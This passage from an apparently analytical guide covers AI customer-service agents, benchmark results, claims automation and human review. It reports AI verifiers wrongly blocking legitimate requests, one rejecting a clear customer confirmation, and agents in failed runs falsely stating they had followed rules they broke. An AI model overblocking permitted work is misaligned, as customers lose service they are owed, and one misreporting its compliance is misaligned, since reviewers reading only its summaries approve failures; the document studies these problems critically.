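Conversations took 5.5 to 5.8 times as long with PolicyGuide as without it, so an airline conversation that had lasted 36 seconds took about three and a half minutes. There were 7 to 11 checks per conversation, so each added roughly 20 seconds. Those pauses would be tolerable in a chat window but hardly on the phone. The checks cost 34 to 56 cents per conversation.

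Verifiers also block legitimate requests. In tasks that required changing a record, PolicyGuard blocked 41 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts to make a change, and ToolGuard blocked 74 percent. Many of these blocks were justified, because an agent may attempt the right change before asking for consent. Others were plainly wrong. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini verifier rejected this confirmation because it was not the single word "yes". The agent passed that task in all four attempts without a guard, but only once with PolicyGuard.

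The verifier can also approve calls it should reject. In one case it accepted the agent's statement that a gift card would cover a flight change, and in another it accepted a flight that did not exist. The airline's software rejected both calls, so neither caused harm.

### Fixed conditions in software

The software caught those two errors because it compared the request with the record instead of relying on what the agent had said. A payment tool can check the approval, the amount and the account in the same way. A check written in code takes almost no time. It still runs if the agent loses track of the rule during a long call, and an email from a vice president doesn't change it. Panavas and colleagues recommend this approach for the most important controls.

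ToolGuard lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 in the airline tasks from 72 to 58 percent. It handled refusals perfectly but blocked so many legitimate changes that the agent completed fewer of them. Its error messages didn't help the agent correct the problem, so the agent tended to retry blindly. A payment tool's error messages should therefore name the missing condition, such as "no approval from a claims handler".

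Code can't check every rule. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline's 43 rules depend on something outside the tool call. Ten of those depend only on a record the airline's software can look up, such as whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. With the 14 rules that need only the call, that makes 24 that code could apply without reading the conversation. The other 19 depend on what the agent and customer said to each other.

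A company can move some of those 19 into software by changing how it collects the answer. If the woman taps "confirm" under a message with the amount and the account, the database records her consent and no model has to interpret her words. On the phone, she could press a key after hearing the details. A verifier is more useful for rules that the company can't check this way, such as one requiring the agent to explain a fee before she agrees to it.

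Persistent customers can also talk agents into concessions the company does not owe them, so software should enforce the limits on refunds and payments too.

In interviews by G2, some buyers of service agents said they keep human checks on refunds, payments and account changes. These checks add protection only if the person examines the record. In HANDBOOK.md, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the rules, often citing the sections it had broken, so a reviewer who read only the agent's summary would approve most of those runs.

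For the woman's payment, the insurer can build a tool that accepts only the claim number from the agent. The tool looks up the approved amount, the approver's role and the bank account on file, and it blocks the payment if one has already gone out. The agent doesn't enter the amount, so it can't enter 50,000 dollars instead of 5,000. Once the bank accepts the transfer, the software sends her a receipt generated from the payment record. If the transfer fails, she gets no receipt, so she has a reason to call back even if the agent told her the money was on its way.

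## Guiding a customer through a technical fault

An agent that guides a customer through a phone repair must rely on the customer to describe the fault and carry out the steps. It has no record that shows whether the repair worked, whereas an insurer's agent that pays a claim can check the record to see whether the money went out.

The agent can check some possible causes in the company's own records, such as whether the provider has suspended the line. For the rest, it depends on the customer, who may not know what a setting is called, may misreport what is on the screen, or may do a step wrongly and say it is done.

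### A mobile-data fault, step by step

Suppose a man writes to his mobile provider from his laptop because web pages no longer load on his phone. The phone has mobile data switched off and is set to use only the old 3G network. The checks below follow the support manual that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) prepared for τ²-bench.

1. The agent looks up his line. It is active, and he has used 3 of his 10 gigabytes this month. This rules out a suspended line and an exhausted data allowance before he has had to do anything.

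2. The agent asks him to turn off Wi-Fi on the phone, because pages that load over his home network would hide the fault. He then reads out what is at the top of the screen. He has four signal bars, so airplane mode is off and the SIM card is working.

3. The agent asks whether mobile data is on. He says yes, but he is looking at the switch for data roaming, just below it. If the agent accepts this, it will search for the fault in the wrong places. It does better to ask him to read out the name of each switch on the page and whether it is on or off. He finds that mobile data is off and turns it on.

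4. He tries a web page again. It loads, but very slowly, so something else is wrong. The agent asks him to open the network mode setting, where he reads "3G only", and then to choose the option that prefers 4G and 5G.

5. He taps the option, leaves the page without pressing "Save" and writes "Done". A speed test is still poor. An agent that takes him at his word will conclude that the network mode was not the cause and may suggest something more drastic. This one asks him to reopen the page and read the setting. It is still 3G, so he changes it again and saves it.

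6. He repeats the speed test, which is now excellent, and turns Wi-Fi back on.

The agent should also become more suspicious of early answers as it rules out other causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 customers have this complaint and mobile data is off on 40 of their phones. If 4 of those 40 say it is on, then 64 customers in all say so, and only 4 of them are wrong. If further checks then find the cause for 54 of the 60 who were right, 10 customers still have an unexplained fault, and 4 of them have misreported the switch. An agent that has run out of ordinary explanations should therefore go back over the customer's first answers before it suggests a reset.

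### A test in which the customer has tools too

In most tests of service agents, the simulated customer can only talk. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer also has a simulated phone, with 30 tools for reading and changing its settings. The agent has 13 tools for the provider's records and none for the phone.

Barres and colleagues describe this arrangement as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which several players act on a shared situation, each sees only part of it, and all receive the same reward. The situation here consists of the provider's database, the state of the phone and the conversation so far. At each turn one player either sends a message or makes a tool call, and only the player who makes a tool call sees its result. If the customer turns off airplane mode, the agent learns of it only when the customer mentions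 it.

For each small fault, the researchers wrote code to create it, code listing the steps that fix it, and code to check that it is gone. A program then combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, and the test uses 114 of them. The program confirmed that the listed steps solve each task and that the task stays unsolved until the customer and agent have completed all of them. This method avoids many of the answer-key errors found in the retail and airline tasks, although Sierra still corrected telecom tasks in 2026.

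In 2025, Barres and colleagues measured how much harder it was for an AI agent to guide a customer than to do the whole job alone. The agent either received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself, or had to guide the customer in using it. GPT-4.1 completed 34 percent of tasks when guiding the customer, 18 percentage points less than when it controlled everything. The o4-mini model completed 42 percent when guiding, a drop of 25 points.

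Agents also struggled to work out what to do. When the researchers gave them the exact sequence of steps, so that they only had to guide the customer, both models did better, especially o4-mini. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, agents that had to guide the customer hardly ever succeeded. Letting agents control the phone themselves helped less on these long tasks than on short ones, so communication was not the only obstacle.

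### What a score of 99 percent shows

These results are now out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had completed 99.3 percent of the telecom tasks, compared with 98.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 98.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gave 98.9 percent for that model. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page score between 98.8 and 99.1 percent, a gap smaller than a single task, since each of the 114 tasks is worth almost 0.9 points.

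The scores depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that, with the test's original prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 98.0 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 92.8 percent. That gives GPT-5.4 a failure rate of 7.2 percent, whereas OpenAI had reported 1.1 percent a month earlier, probably because it had used adjusted prompts.

Kang and colleagues got a far lower result from GPT-5.4, which completed only 19 percent of the telecom tasks on all four attempts before they added a guard that supplied each next step. Requiring four successes can't explain a gap this large. If 7.2 percent of attempts fail, at most 28.8 percent of sets of four can contain a failure, so at least 71 percent of tasks should succeed all four times. The two teams must have run or scored the model differently. A provider can't assume that its agent will reach a published score just because it uses the same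 model.

A score near 99 percent shows that an agent can follow a manual of moderate length, keep track of a dozen possible causes and give one instruction at a time. The models of early 2025 could not do this. But the simulated customer is unusually dependable. Its instructions forbid it to invent the result of a check, touch the phone unasked or attempt several actions at once. The test would count the mistakes of the man who read the wrong switch and forgot to press "Save" as simulator errors.

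Reviewers found mistakes by the simulated customer in 8 of 50 telecom conversations (16 percent), compared with 40 percent in retail and 47 percent in airline tasks. In 3 of the 8, the mistake prevented the agent from finishing. Reliable simulated customers make the test fairer to agents, but they also remove much of what makes telephone support difficult.

Barres and colleagues varied the customer's character. In some tasks the customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with a phone, and in others a 64-year-old retired librarian who is easily flustered and worries about losing her photographs when asked to restart her phone. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no description, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the gap in knowledge between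 an expert and a novice.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer with real people while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. It covers only τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, but its design would suit telecom well.

End-state scoring is lenient here as well. An agent passes if the final speed test is excellent, even if it had the customer change five settings needlessly. Harmful advice hardly arises, because the most drastic fixes in the manual are restarting the phone and resetting its connection settings, which don't delete the customer's photos.

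Agents do much worse when nobody has listed the possible causes for them. Anthropic also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenRCA, a set of 335 software failures from three real companies' systems. The model had to work out from 68.5 gigabytes of logs and measurements which component failed, when and why. It fully identified the cause in 32.7 percent of the telecom cases. These are problems for engineers and involve no customer, and newer models may do better. Still, a provider should expect agents to do worse on faults that aren't in the manual than they do on τ²-bench.

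### Support in Japanese

A high score in English doesn't guarantee good support in another language. Yano and colleagues ran the same 114 telecom tasks in English and Japanese, counting empty and garbled replies as failures in both.

| Telecom tasks completed | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 91% |
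| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | 89% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 50% |
| llm-jp-4.1-8b | 75% | 52% |

gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 8 points in English but trailed it by 26 in Japanese. Even llm-jp-4.1-8b, from a project to build Japanese models, did worse in Japanese than in English. The Japanese version of the test uses a different model to play the customer, so language may not explain every difference.

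Kimi-K3's drop is partly due to the test's instruction to produce output in JSON, a data format for programs. In Japanese, the model often followed this literally and sent the customer computer code instead of a sentence. Yano and colleagues plan to remove the instruction. A provider could have the same fault in its own instructions and never notice it in English.

Translation needs particular care in technical support because the agent's words must match those on the customer's screen. Three native speakers who had worked in telecom support reviewed the Japanese manual, since a literal translation may not be the term people use. Names can also cause problems earlier in the call. When Yano and colleagues tried plain machine translation, customers gave their names in Japanese script but the database stored them in English, so some look-ups failed.

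The scoring fault that inflated small models' scores in the airline tasks was just as serious in the telecom tasks. Correcting it cut Qwen3.5-4B's score in English from 98.7 to 52.0 percent. In Japanese, the model completed 33.6 percent of the tasks and sometimes switched to another language partway through.

### Repeat contact as a measure of success

A provider can't inspect the customer's phone after a real call, but it can measure repeat contact, the share of customers who get in touch again about the same fault within a set period, such as seven days. The provider can use this to identify an agent that closes cases too soon. A real customer who hears "restart it and you should be fine" may say thank you and hang up, whereas a simulated customer stays until the phone works.

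Suppose a provider sends 1,000 faults to its agent and 1,000 to human representatives. The agent marks 900 as resolved and the representatives mark 820. Within a week, 230 of the agent's 900 customers report the same fault again, as do 60 of the representatives' 820. That leaves at most 670 faults resolved by the agent and at most 760 by the representatives, so the representatives now rank higher.

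For a fair comparison, the provider has to assign faults at random, or the agent may get the easy ones. It also has to match contacts across phone, chat and shops, because a customer the agent didn't help may well try another route. If the provider pays its supplier for each resolved problem, the contract should count a problem as resolved only once the period has passed without a repeat contact.

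Some customers whose fault isn't fixed never contact the provider again. They give up, ask a relative or change provider, so the provider should message a random sample of customers a few days later to ask whether the fault has gone. Repeat contacts also don't reveal cases where a customer's phone works after a reset that deleted her photographs. To find those cases, the provider has to search its transcripts for every irreversible step the agent recommended and have someone check whether it was necessary.

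### A procedure for safe guidance

The agent should first confirm the exact device and software version, then take its instructions from the guide for that model. Otherwise it may describe a menu that doesn't exist, much as Cursor's support bot made up a device limit. It should also ask whether the customer is calling on the faulty phone, since a restart would end the call. If so, it can arrange to call back on another number.

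Next, the agent should check everything it can without the customer's help, such as the line, the bill and any known outage. Then it can ask the customer to make changes one at a time, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Step | Can the customer undo it? | What the agent does first |
|---|---|---|
| Read a setting | Nothing to undo | Asks for the words on the screen |
| Flip a switch, such as mobile data | Yes | Checks that this won't cut off the conversation |
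| Change a value, such as the network mode | Only if somebody noted the old one | Records the old value |
| Reset all network settings | Partly, by re-entering saved Wi-Fi passwords | Explains what will be lost and gets a clear yes |
| Erase the phone | No, unless there is a backup | Passes the case to a human representative |

After each change, the agent should check both the setting and the fault. If the setting hasn't changed, the customer should try the step again. If it has changed and the fault remains, the customer should normally put the old value back, so that changes that didn't help don't build up on the phone. For the last check, the customer should repeat whatever they were doing when the fault appeared.

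The company also has to decide when the agent must stop troubleshooting. In τ²-bench, the manual requires the agent to try every possible fix before it transfers the customer, which does little harm when every fix is mild. A real provider might have the agent stop after two failed attempts at the same step, or when only irreversible steps remain. Some faults call for an immediate stop. Under the τ²-bench manual, the agent transfers a customer with a locked SIM card straight to technical support, which is sensible because repeated wrong unlock codes can disable a card permanently. The agent should also stop if the battery is swollen or overheating, and tell the customer to stop using the phone.

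The provider's software can enforce these limits by releasing the reset instructions only after the agent has recorded the earlier checks and the customer's consent. The model could still describe a reset in its own words, so the provider should also scan outgoing messages and hold any that include an irreversible step the software hasn't released.

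## Handling an insurance claim and handing decisions to people

After the woman calls about her burst pipe, the insurer still has to collect her documents, check her cover, value the damage and decide what to pay. AI now helps with most of this work, often through separate programs that the customer never talks to.

### From first report to appeal

| Stage | What AI does | What an error costs | Can the insurer reverse it? |
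|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Records the loss and opens the claim | The claim reaches the wrong team, or carries wrong facts | Easily, if somebody notices early |
| Document collection | Reads receipts, reports and photographs, and summarises long files | A misread page distorts every later stage | Yes, if it keeps the originals |
| Coverage check | Compares the facts with the policy's terms | A false promise of cover or a wrong refusal | Easily before the decision, afterwards only if somebody reopens the claim |
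| Valuation | Estimates repair costs from pictures | The customer gets too little, or the insurer pays too much | It can add to a low payment but may never recover an overpayment |
| Fraud review | Flags unusual claims | An honest customer waits under suspicion, or a fraudster gets paid | It can lift the flag but can't give back the lost weeks |
| Decision | Approves some simple claims | A wrong refusal or a wrong payment | A refusal usually stands unless the customer objects |
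| Payment | Sends the approved amount | Money goes out twice or to the wrong person | Often not |
| Appeal | Gathers the file for the person who decides | The insurer confirms its own mistake | Only if she goes on to an outside body, such as a court |

Fraud detection shows why a person often needs to check an AI's result. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the honest ones. It then flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three quarters of the flagged claims are honest. A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse a claim, though it does justify having a person read the file.

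### A partial denial

The builder estimates the repairs at 9,200 dollars, with 4,200 for drying out the kitchen and replacing the cupboards and 5,000 for replacing the boards under and behind the sink. The woman uploads the estimate and a dozen photographs. Software that analyzes the photographs labels the swollen boards "long-term rot", and her policy excludes damage from slow leaks.

If the policy covers everything, she gets 5,000 dollars, the most it pays for water damage. If it excludes the boards, she gets 4,200 dollars less the 1,000 deductible, or 3,200 dollars. The label on the photographs costs her 1,800 dollars. A claims handler opens the case, sees a recommended payment of 3,200 dollars and approves it.

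She appeals, writing that the boards were sound on Friday and swelled because water stood on them from Saturday until she came home on Sunday night. She had told the agent this on the phone, but its summary left out that she was away. A second handler listens to the recording, compares the photographs with a plumber's report, and pays the remaining 1,800 dollars.

The insurer has corrected the payment, but for six weeks she couldn't afford to replace the boards. If she had accepted the first letter, nobody would have found the mistake.

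### Insurers' own figures

At Lemonade, a US insurer that built its claims operation around automation, the chatbot Jim was taking 96 percent of first reports by the end of 2025, and automation handled about 55 percent of all claims, according to company figures in TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026). At least 41 percent of claims must therefore have started with the chatbot and needed a person later, so handovers are routine even at a highly automated insurer.

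Neither figure includes an error rate. An insurance claim that software "handled" may have ended in a correct payment, a wrong payment or no payment.

Other insurers seem well behind. In a survey of 400 insurance executives for Earnix, which sells software to insurers, 23 percent said their companies used AI for claims processing, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *AI Is Everywhere in Insurance, But The Real Race Has Just Begun*. The announcements by Hippo and Guardian are also about volume, not accuracy.

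The most detailed descriptions of errors come from people who have worked on claims. Ahmad Jackson worked in the claims department of a major insurer when it began using AI for first reports. The AI was meant to speed up routine claims and send hard ones to people. Jackson said it often put claims in the wrong category instead, so adjusters had to reroute them and correct faulty summaries. He still thinks AI is suitable for simple administration, such as extending a customer's car rental.

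Sandy Avina, a former adjuster and now a consultant, said that a smudge on a lawyer's letter can lead a model to invent text, and that a summary that omits one detail from a medical report can change the payout. Customers often don't know that AI was involved and blame the adjuster. We can't tell from these accounts how often such errors happen.

### Claims adjusters' reviews

Many of Jackson's colleagues appear to agree with him. In an August 2026 analysis, Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, found that 98 percent of claims adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53 percent across all jobs (Claims Journal, 2026). One reviewer complained of often spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes that supervisors had not checked.

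The 98 percent is a share of comments, not of adjusters. People choose whether to write a review and whether to mention AI in it, and those with a grievance may be more likely to do both. Glassdoor also counts a comment as negative whenever the reviewer puts it under "cons", whatever the complaint is about.

Many employee complaints about AI have nothing to do with accuracy. HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that, across all jobs, 20 percent of critical comments expressed fear of replacement, 14 percent objected to compulsory use and 13 percent said AI was getting in the way of the core business. Adjusters have particular reason to fear replacement, since 13,100 adjuster jobs disappeared in a year, and those who have just seen colleagues laid off may well resent the software even if it works perfectly.

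How managers handle AI also matters. The AIDE Institute, a research group that tracks companies' use of AI, compared employee reviews with how far each company had carried out its AI plans. Where leaders' statements about AI went beyond what the company had put into practice, 27.5 percent of AI-related reviews were negative, compared with 7.2 percent where practice was ahead of the statements, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026).

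The Glassdoor figure is good evidence that adjusters who write about AI dislike how their employers use it, but it is very weak evidence of how many claims AI gets wrong. An insurer can measure AI's errors directly by tracking the time its adjusters spend correcting AI-prepared files.

### Policyholders' trust

Policyholders accept AI for general questions, but trust drops to 45 percent for filing a claim, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers are bullish on AI, but policyholders want a human on standby* (2026). The survey appears to come from Hi Marley, which sells messaging software to insurers and so has a commercial interest in how they talk to customers. "Trust" is also vague. A customer may trust an agent to write down the date of a leak but not to decide whether she gets paid, and the figure doesn't show whether she would use the agent anyway.

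Better evidence comes from a Pew Research Center survey of a representative sample of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 46 percent wanted AI to have no part in health insurance claim decisions, and only 5 percent would let it decide without human review. People were much more open to AI for scheduling and translation. The question was about health insurance, where the stakes are usually higher than in a claim for a kitchen floor.

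In a survey of 2,000 British adults by KPMG UK (2026), 36 percent said they would accept a fully automated claims process in return for lower premiums, although 90 percent also called human interaction important. People may be less willing after a serious loss. *Consumers want AI speed and a human agent* (Recamara, 2026) reports that only 6 percent would rely on AI alone in an accident or major claim, but that survey came from a trade body for human insurance agents.

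Customers' behavior is better evidence than their survey answers. San Jose (2026) reports in *Carrier switching spikes where digital claims fail most* that customers are most likely to change insurer where digital claims go wrong. People whose property is a total loss get the same digital process as everyone else, although it isn't designed for them.

### Automatic approval and automatic denial

Paying small claims automatically can be sensible even when the software makes mistakes. Let c be the cost of having a person review a claim, p the share of claims that the insurer should refuse, d the share of those that a reviewer would catch, and L the size of the claim. On average, a review saves p × d × L, so it is worth its cost only when

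L > c / (p × d)

In an invented example, a review costs 60 dollars, 3 percent of claims deserve refusal, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those. On average, a review then saves more than it costs only for claims above 2,500 dollars. Below that threshold, the insurer loses less by paying every claim without review, and honest customers get their money at once.

If fraudsters learn the limit and the share of bad claims among small ones rises to 15 percent, the threshold falls to 500 dollars. An insurer that approves claims automatically should therefore keep the limit confidential and have people review a random sample of the claims below it, so that it notices when the share of bad claims rises.

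Automatic denial is different because the customer bears the cost of a mistake, and the insurer may never learn of it. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims and is wrong about 50 of them, each worth 2,000 dollars. If ten of those customers appeal and win, the insurer pays them 20,000 dollars and keeps the 80,000 it owes the others. A wrong approval appears in its accounts as a loss, but these wrong refusals look like savings. Tuning the software on the company's financial results would therefore probably make it refuse more claims.

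Lemonade, for all its automation, said in 2021 that it had never let AI decline a claim automatically and never would.

A person should make the final decision to refuse a claim, even when the refusal looks simple, because the record may be wrong, especially if the customer disputes it. If the record shows that a policy ended a year before the loss, the agent can tell the customer immediately, since she would probably rather know now than in three weeks. It can also ask her for any evidence to the contrary.

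Insurers' trade groups object to such requirements. Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) reports that when Florida considered a bill to ban AI-only denials, Robert Passmore of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told legislators that limits on AI could slow the claims process and that AI can reduce errors. WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025) reports that industry representatives also argued that existing law already covered fair claims handling, while hospitals' and doctors' associations, whose members submit claims, supported the bill.

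The objection about delay has little force for claims that an insurer pays in full, since the bill would not have applied to them. It is stronger for partial payments, because a person would have had to approve every reduction, even when software cut a builder's estimate by only 50 dollars. A legislature could address that concern by exempting small reductions that the customer accepts.

### US rules

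Most US laws that require a human decision apply only to health insurance. Seven states passed such laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are now in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027, and the one in Illinois takes effect a year later. California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland already had laws on the subject.

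The wording of these laws determines how much protection they give:

- Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must disclose their use of AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Alabama has a similar rule.
- Arizona requires a licensed physician to make an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", as Arcand (2025), in *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials*, reports.
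- Texas goes furthest. An automated system may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", although insurers may use one for administration and fraud detection, according to the American Medical Association.

An insurer could arguably satisfy a "sole basis" rule by having an employee click "approve" on each refusal. Arizona's wording makes that harder. Some states draw this distinction deliberately. Oklahoma, for example, advanced a proposal that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

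Florida's bill covered insurers in general, so it would have protected the woman with the burst pipe. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026), published by a business group that opposed the bill, says a qualified person would have had to review the claim independently, apply the policy's terms and confirm any AI recommendation. The denial letter would have had to state that AI was not the only factor. The House passed the bill, but both versions died in Senate committees on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

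For home insurance, the main national guidance is a model bulletin adopted in December 2023 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state regulators. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies when an insurer uses AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*, but it is not itself a law or regulation. An insurer should have a written AI programme covering governance, notice to consumers, internal controls and outside suppliers, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025).

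By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026), and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance. Only Hawaii adopted it after March 2025. Enforcement is just beginning. Mondaq found no significant enforcement in spring 2025, but in August 2026 regulators were adding AI governance to their examinations of insurers, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026).

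The bulletin does not require a person to make the decision. But under older claims-practices laws in most states, an insurer must give a reasonable explanation for a denial, whether a person or a program made it. "Our system identified long-term rot" would hardly qualify, because it omits the clause the insurer relied on and what the woman could send to prove the finding wrong.

A federal executive order from December 2025 is meant to override most state rules on AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the seven new health insurance laws came after the December order.

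### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance but not claims handling, so those duties don't apply to the kitchen claim. The Act still requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority addressed the remaining uses in an August 2025 opinion. The opinion advises national supervisors on how to apply existing insurance law to AI and creates no new law. The authority expects human oversight, records and understandable explanations in proportion to the risk.

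Under EU and UK data-protection law, if software alone makes a significant decision about a customer, the customer can generally ask for a human to review it, give their side and contest the result. This right doesn't apply if a handler took a real part in the decision, so whether a customer has it can depend on what counts as taking part.

The Financial Conduct Authority's rules also require British insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, keep customers informed of progress and not reject claims unreasonably. These rules don't require a person to make the decision, but an insurer can't excuse an unreasonable refusal by blaming its software.

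| Rule | Human decision | Explanation | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | No | Notice that the insurer uses AI | Written AI programme |
| US state laws on health cover | Usually, for denials | Some require disclosure of AI use | Some give the state power to inspect |
| EU AI Act, for a home claim | No | Notice that the customer is dealing with AI | No specific duty |
| European authority's opinion | Oversight in proportion to risk | Yes, as guidance | Yes, as guidance |
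| EU and UK data-protection law | On request, after a significant decision by software alone | Information about the automated decision | General duty to show compliance |
| UK conduct rules | No | Reasons for rejecting a complaint | Complaint records |

### A handover that works

A handover works when the person who receives the case can take the next step without asking the customer to repeat herself, and the customer knows who has her case and when she will hear back. A complete file is not enough if the customer has no idea whether anyone is reading it.

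The company should decide in advance what triggers a handover, and software should apply those triggers wherever it can. The agent's own sense of difficulty is a useful addition but a bad substitute, because an agent that has misread a clause will not think the case is difficult. An insurer might use these rules:

| Trigger | Who takes over | When the customer hears |
|---|---|---|
| Water is still running, or the home is unsafe | Emergency team | On the same call |
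| The customer asks for a person | First available representative | On the same call, or at a booked time that day |
| Her statement conflicts with the file | Claims handler | Within two working days |
| The software recommends refusing or reducing the claim | Claims handler with authority to pay it in full | By a date the agent gives her |
| She disputes the decision | A handler who had no part in it | By a date in the insurer's reply |

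Customers should have to ask for a person only once. The invented bank in *τ-Knowledge* normally makes them ask four times, which would be a poor model for an insurer. Hi Marley (2025) also warned insurers in an earlier survey that customers must be able to reach a human easily.

The file should contain the original material as well as a summary, given the trouble that faulty summaries caused Jackson's colleagues. For the burst pipe, the handler needs:

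- how the woman proved her identity, and what that check allows her to do
- her account of the leak in her own words, linked to that point in the recording
- the photographs, the builder's estimate and the clauses the agent consulted
- anything the agent told her about cover, money or dates
- the question that the handler has to answer, which here is whether the boards were damaged before Saturday

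The last item is easy to leave out, but without it, the handler sees a claim with a recommended payment and has no reason to look at the boards.

How long she waits depends mainly on how busy the handlers are. If calls reach a single handler at random and vary widely in length, standard queueing theory gives the average wait as

wait = average call length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the handler's time that calls take up. With 12-minute calls, a handler who is busy 80 percent of the time keeps callers waiting 48 minutes on average. At 95 percent the wait is nearly four hours. Customers wait less when several handlers share a queue, but the time still rises steeply as the team approaches full capacity. An insurer that cuts its staff to match the average number of handovers will therefore have very long queues, and a burst of frozen pipes in January will make them longer.

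For the same reason, adding handoff triggers without more staff can make service worse. The agent should offer to book a call instead of leaving the woman on hold, and it should give her a waiting time based on the actual queue.

### Whether human review catches errors

The first handler on the woman's claim looked at the recommendation and approved it. Reviews like this meet some legal requirements but catch few errors.

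In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to open a patient's file, let alone judge it. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said the system was a way to speed up payment and didn't stop anyone getting care, because the review took place after treatment.

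The recommendation can mislead even reviewers who read the file. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent. Deciding whether a photograph shows old rot or swelling from a single weekend is a similar kind of judgment, though reading a claim is not the same as reading a scan.

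Experience helped in that experiment, but insurers may soon have fewer experienced adjusters. Postings for entry-level adjusters have roughly halved, while senior postings remain about 80 percent above their 2017 level, according to Carrier Management (2026). Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* points out that hiring fewer junior adjusters now could leave too few experienced people for complex claims later.

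In *InsClaimBench*, claims experts who could consult the rules decided far more claims correctly than any of the models. Careful review by a person is therefore worth having, but its benefit is lost if the handler only approves the model's recommendations.

Insurers often look at how many recommendations their handlers overturn, but this number is ambiguous. If handlers overturn 1 percent of refusals, the software may be nearly always right, or the handlers may not be reading. An insurer can find out with a test:

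1. Two experts work through 100 closed claims without seeing any recommendation and agree on the right outcome for each.
2. The insurer attaches a correct recommendation to 50 of them and a plausible wrong one to the other 50.
3. It mixes copies into handlers' normal queues over several weeks, and blocks any letter or payment from going out.
4. It counts how many wrong recommendations the handlers catch, and how many correct ones they overturn.

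Suppose the reviewers catch 20 of the 50 wrong refusals, or 40 percent. If 100 of every 1,000 refusals the software recommends are wrong, about 60 of those will still reach customers. With only 50 cases, the catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, but that is precise enough to tell a real review from a formality.

A low catch rate is often due to a lack of time. If 300 files a day go to four handlers who each work seven and a half hours, they have six minutes per file. If reading the documents properly takes 12, the insurer's staffing leaves time for only half of the reading, whatever its procedures require. Handlers also need the authority to pay a claim in full. If a manager questions them whenever they overturn a refusal but never when they approve one, they will soon overturn fewer.

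The insurer can also have the handler look at the photographs and record her own view before the software shows its recommendation, so that the recommendation can't influence that view. This takes longer, so it is best reserved for refusals and large reductions. On an appeal, the second handler should likewise go through the evidence before reading the first handler's letter.

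## Deciding which tasks to automate and monitoring the result

An insurer can automate part of a water-damage call and leave the rest to staff. For example, it can let the AI agent open claims but not pay them, or quote the deductible but not decide whether a leak was sudden. Staff have limited time to check the agent's work, so they should focus on the tasks where its mistakes would do the most harm.

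### Ranking tasks by expected harm

To compare tasks, the insurer can estimate what each type of error costs in a year:

cost = n × e × s × L

where n is how often the agent does the task, e is its error rate, s is the share of errors that end in a loss, and L is the average loss. Reversibility and the chance of detection both affect s. It is low when somebody usually notices the error in time and can undo it, and close to 1 when nobody notices or nothing can be undone.

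1. List the tasks narrowly. "Claims" is too broad, because opening a claim and changing the bank account for a payment carry very different risks.

2. Estimate the error rate for each task, from tests before launch and from calls that people have read afterwards.

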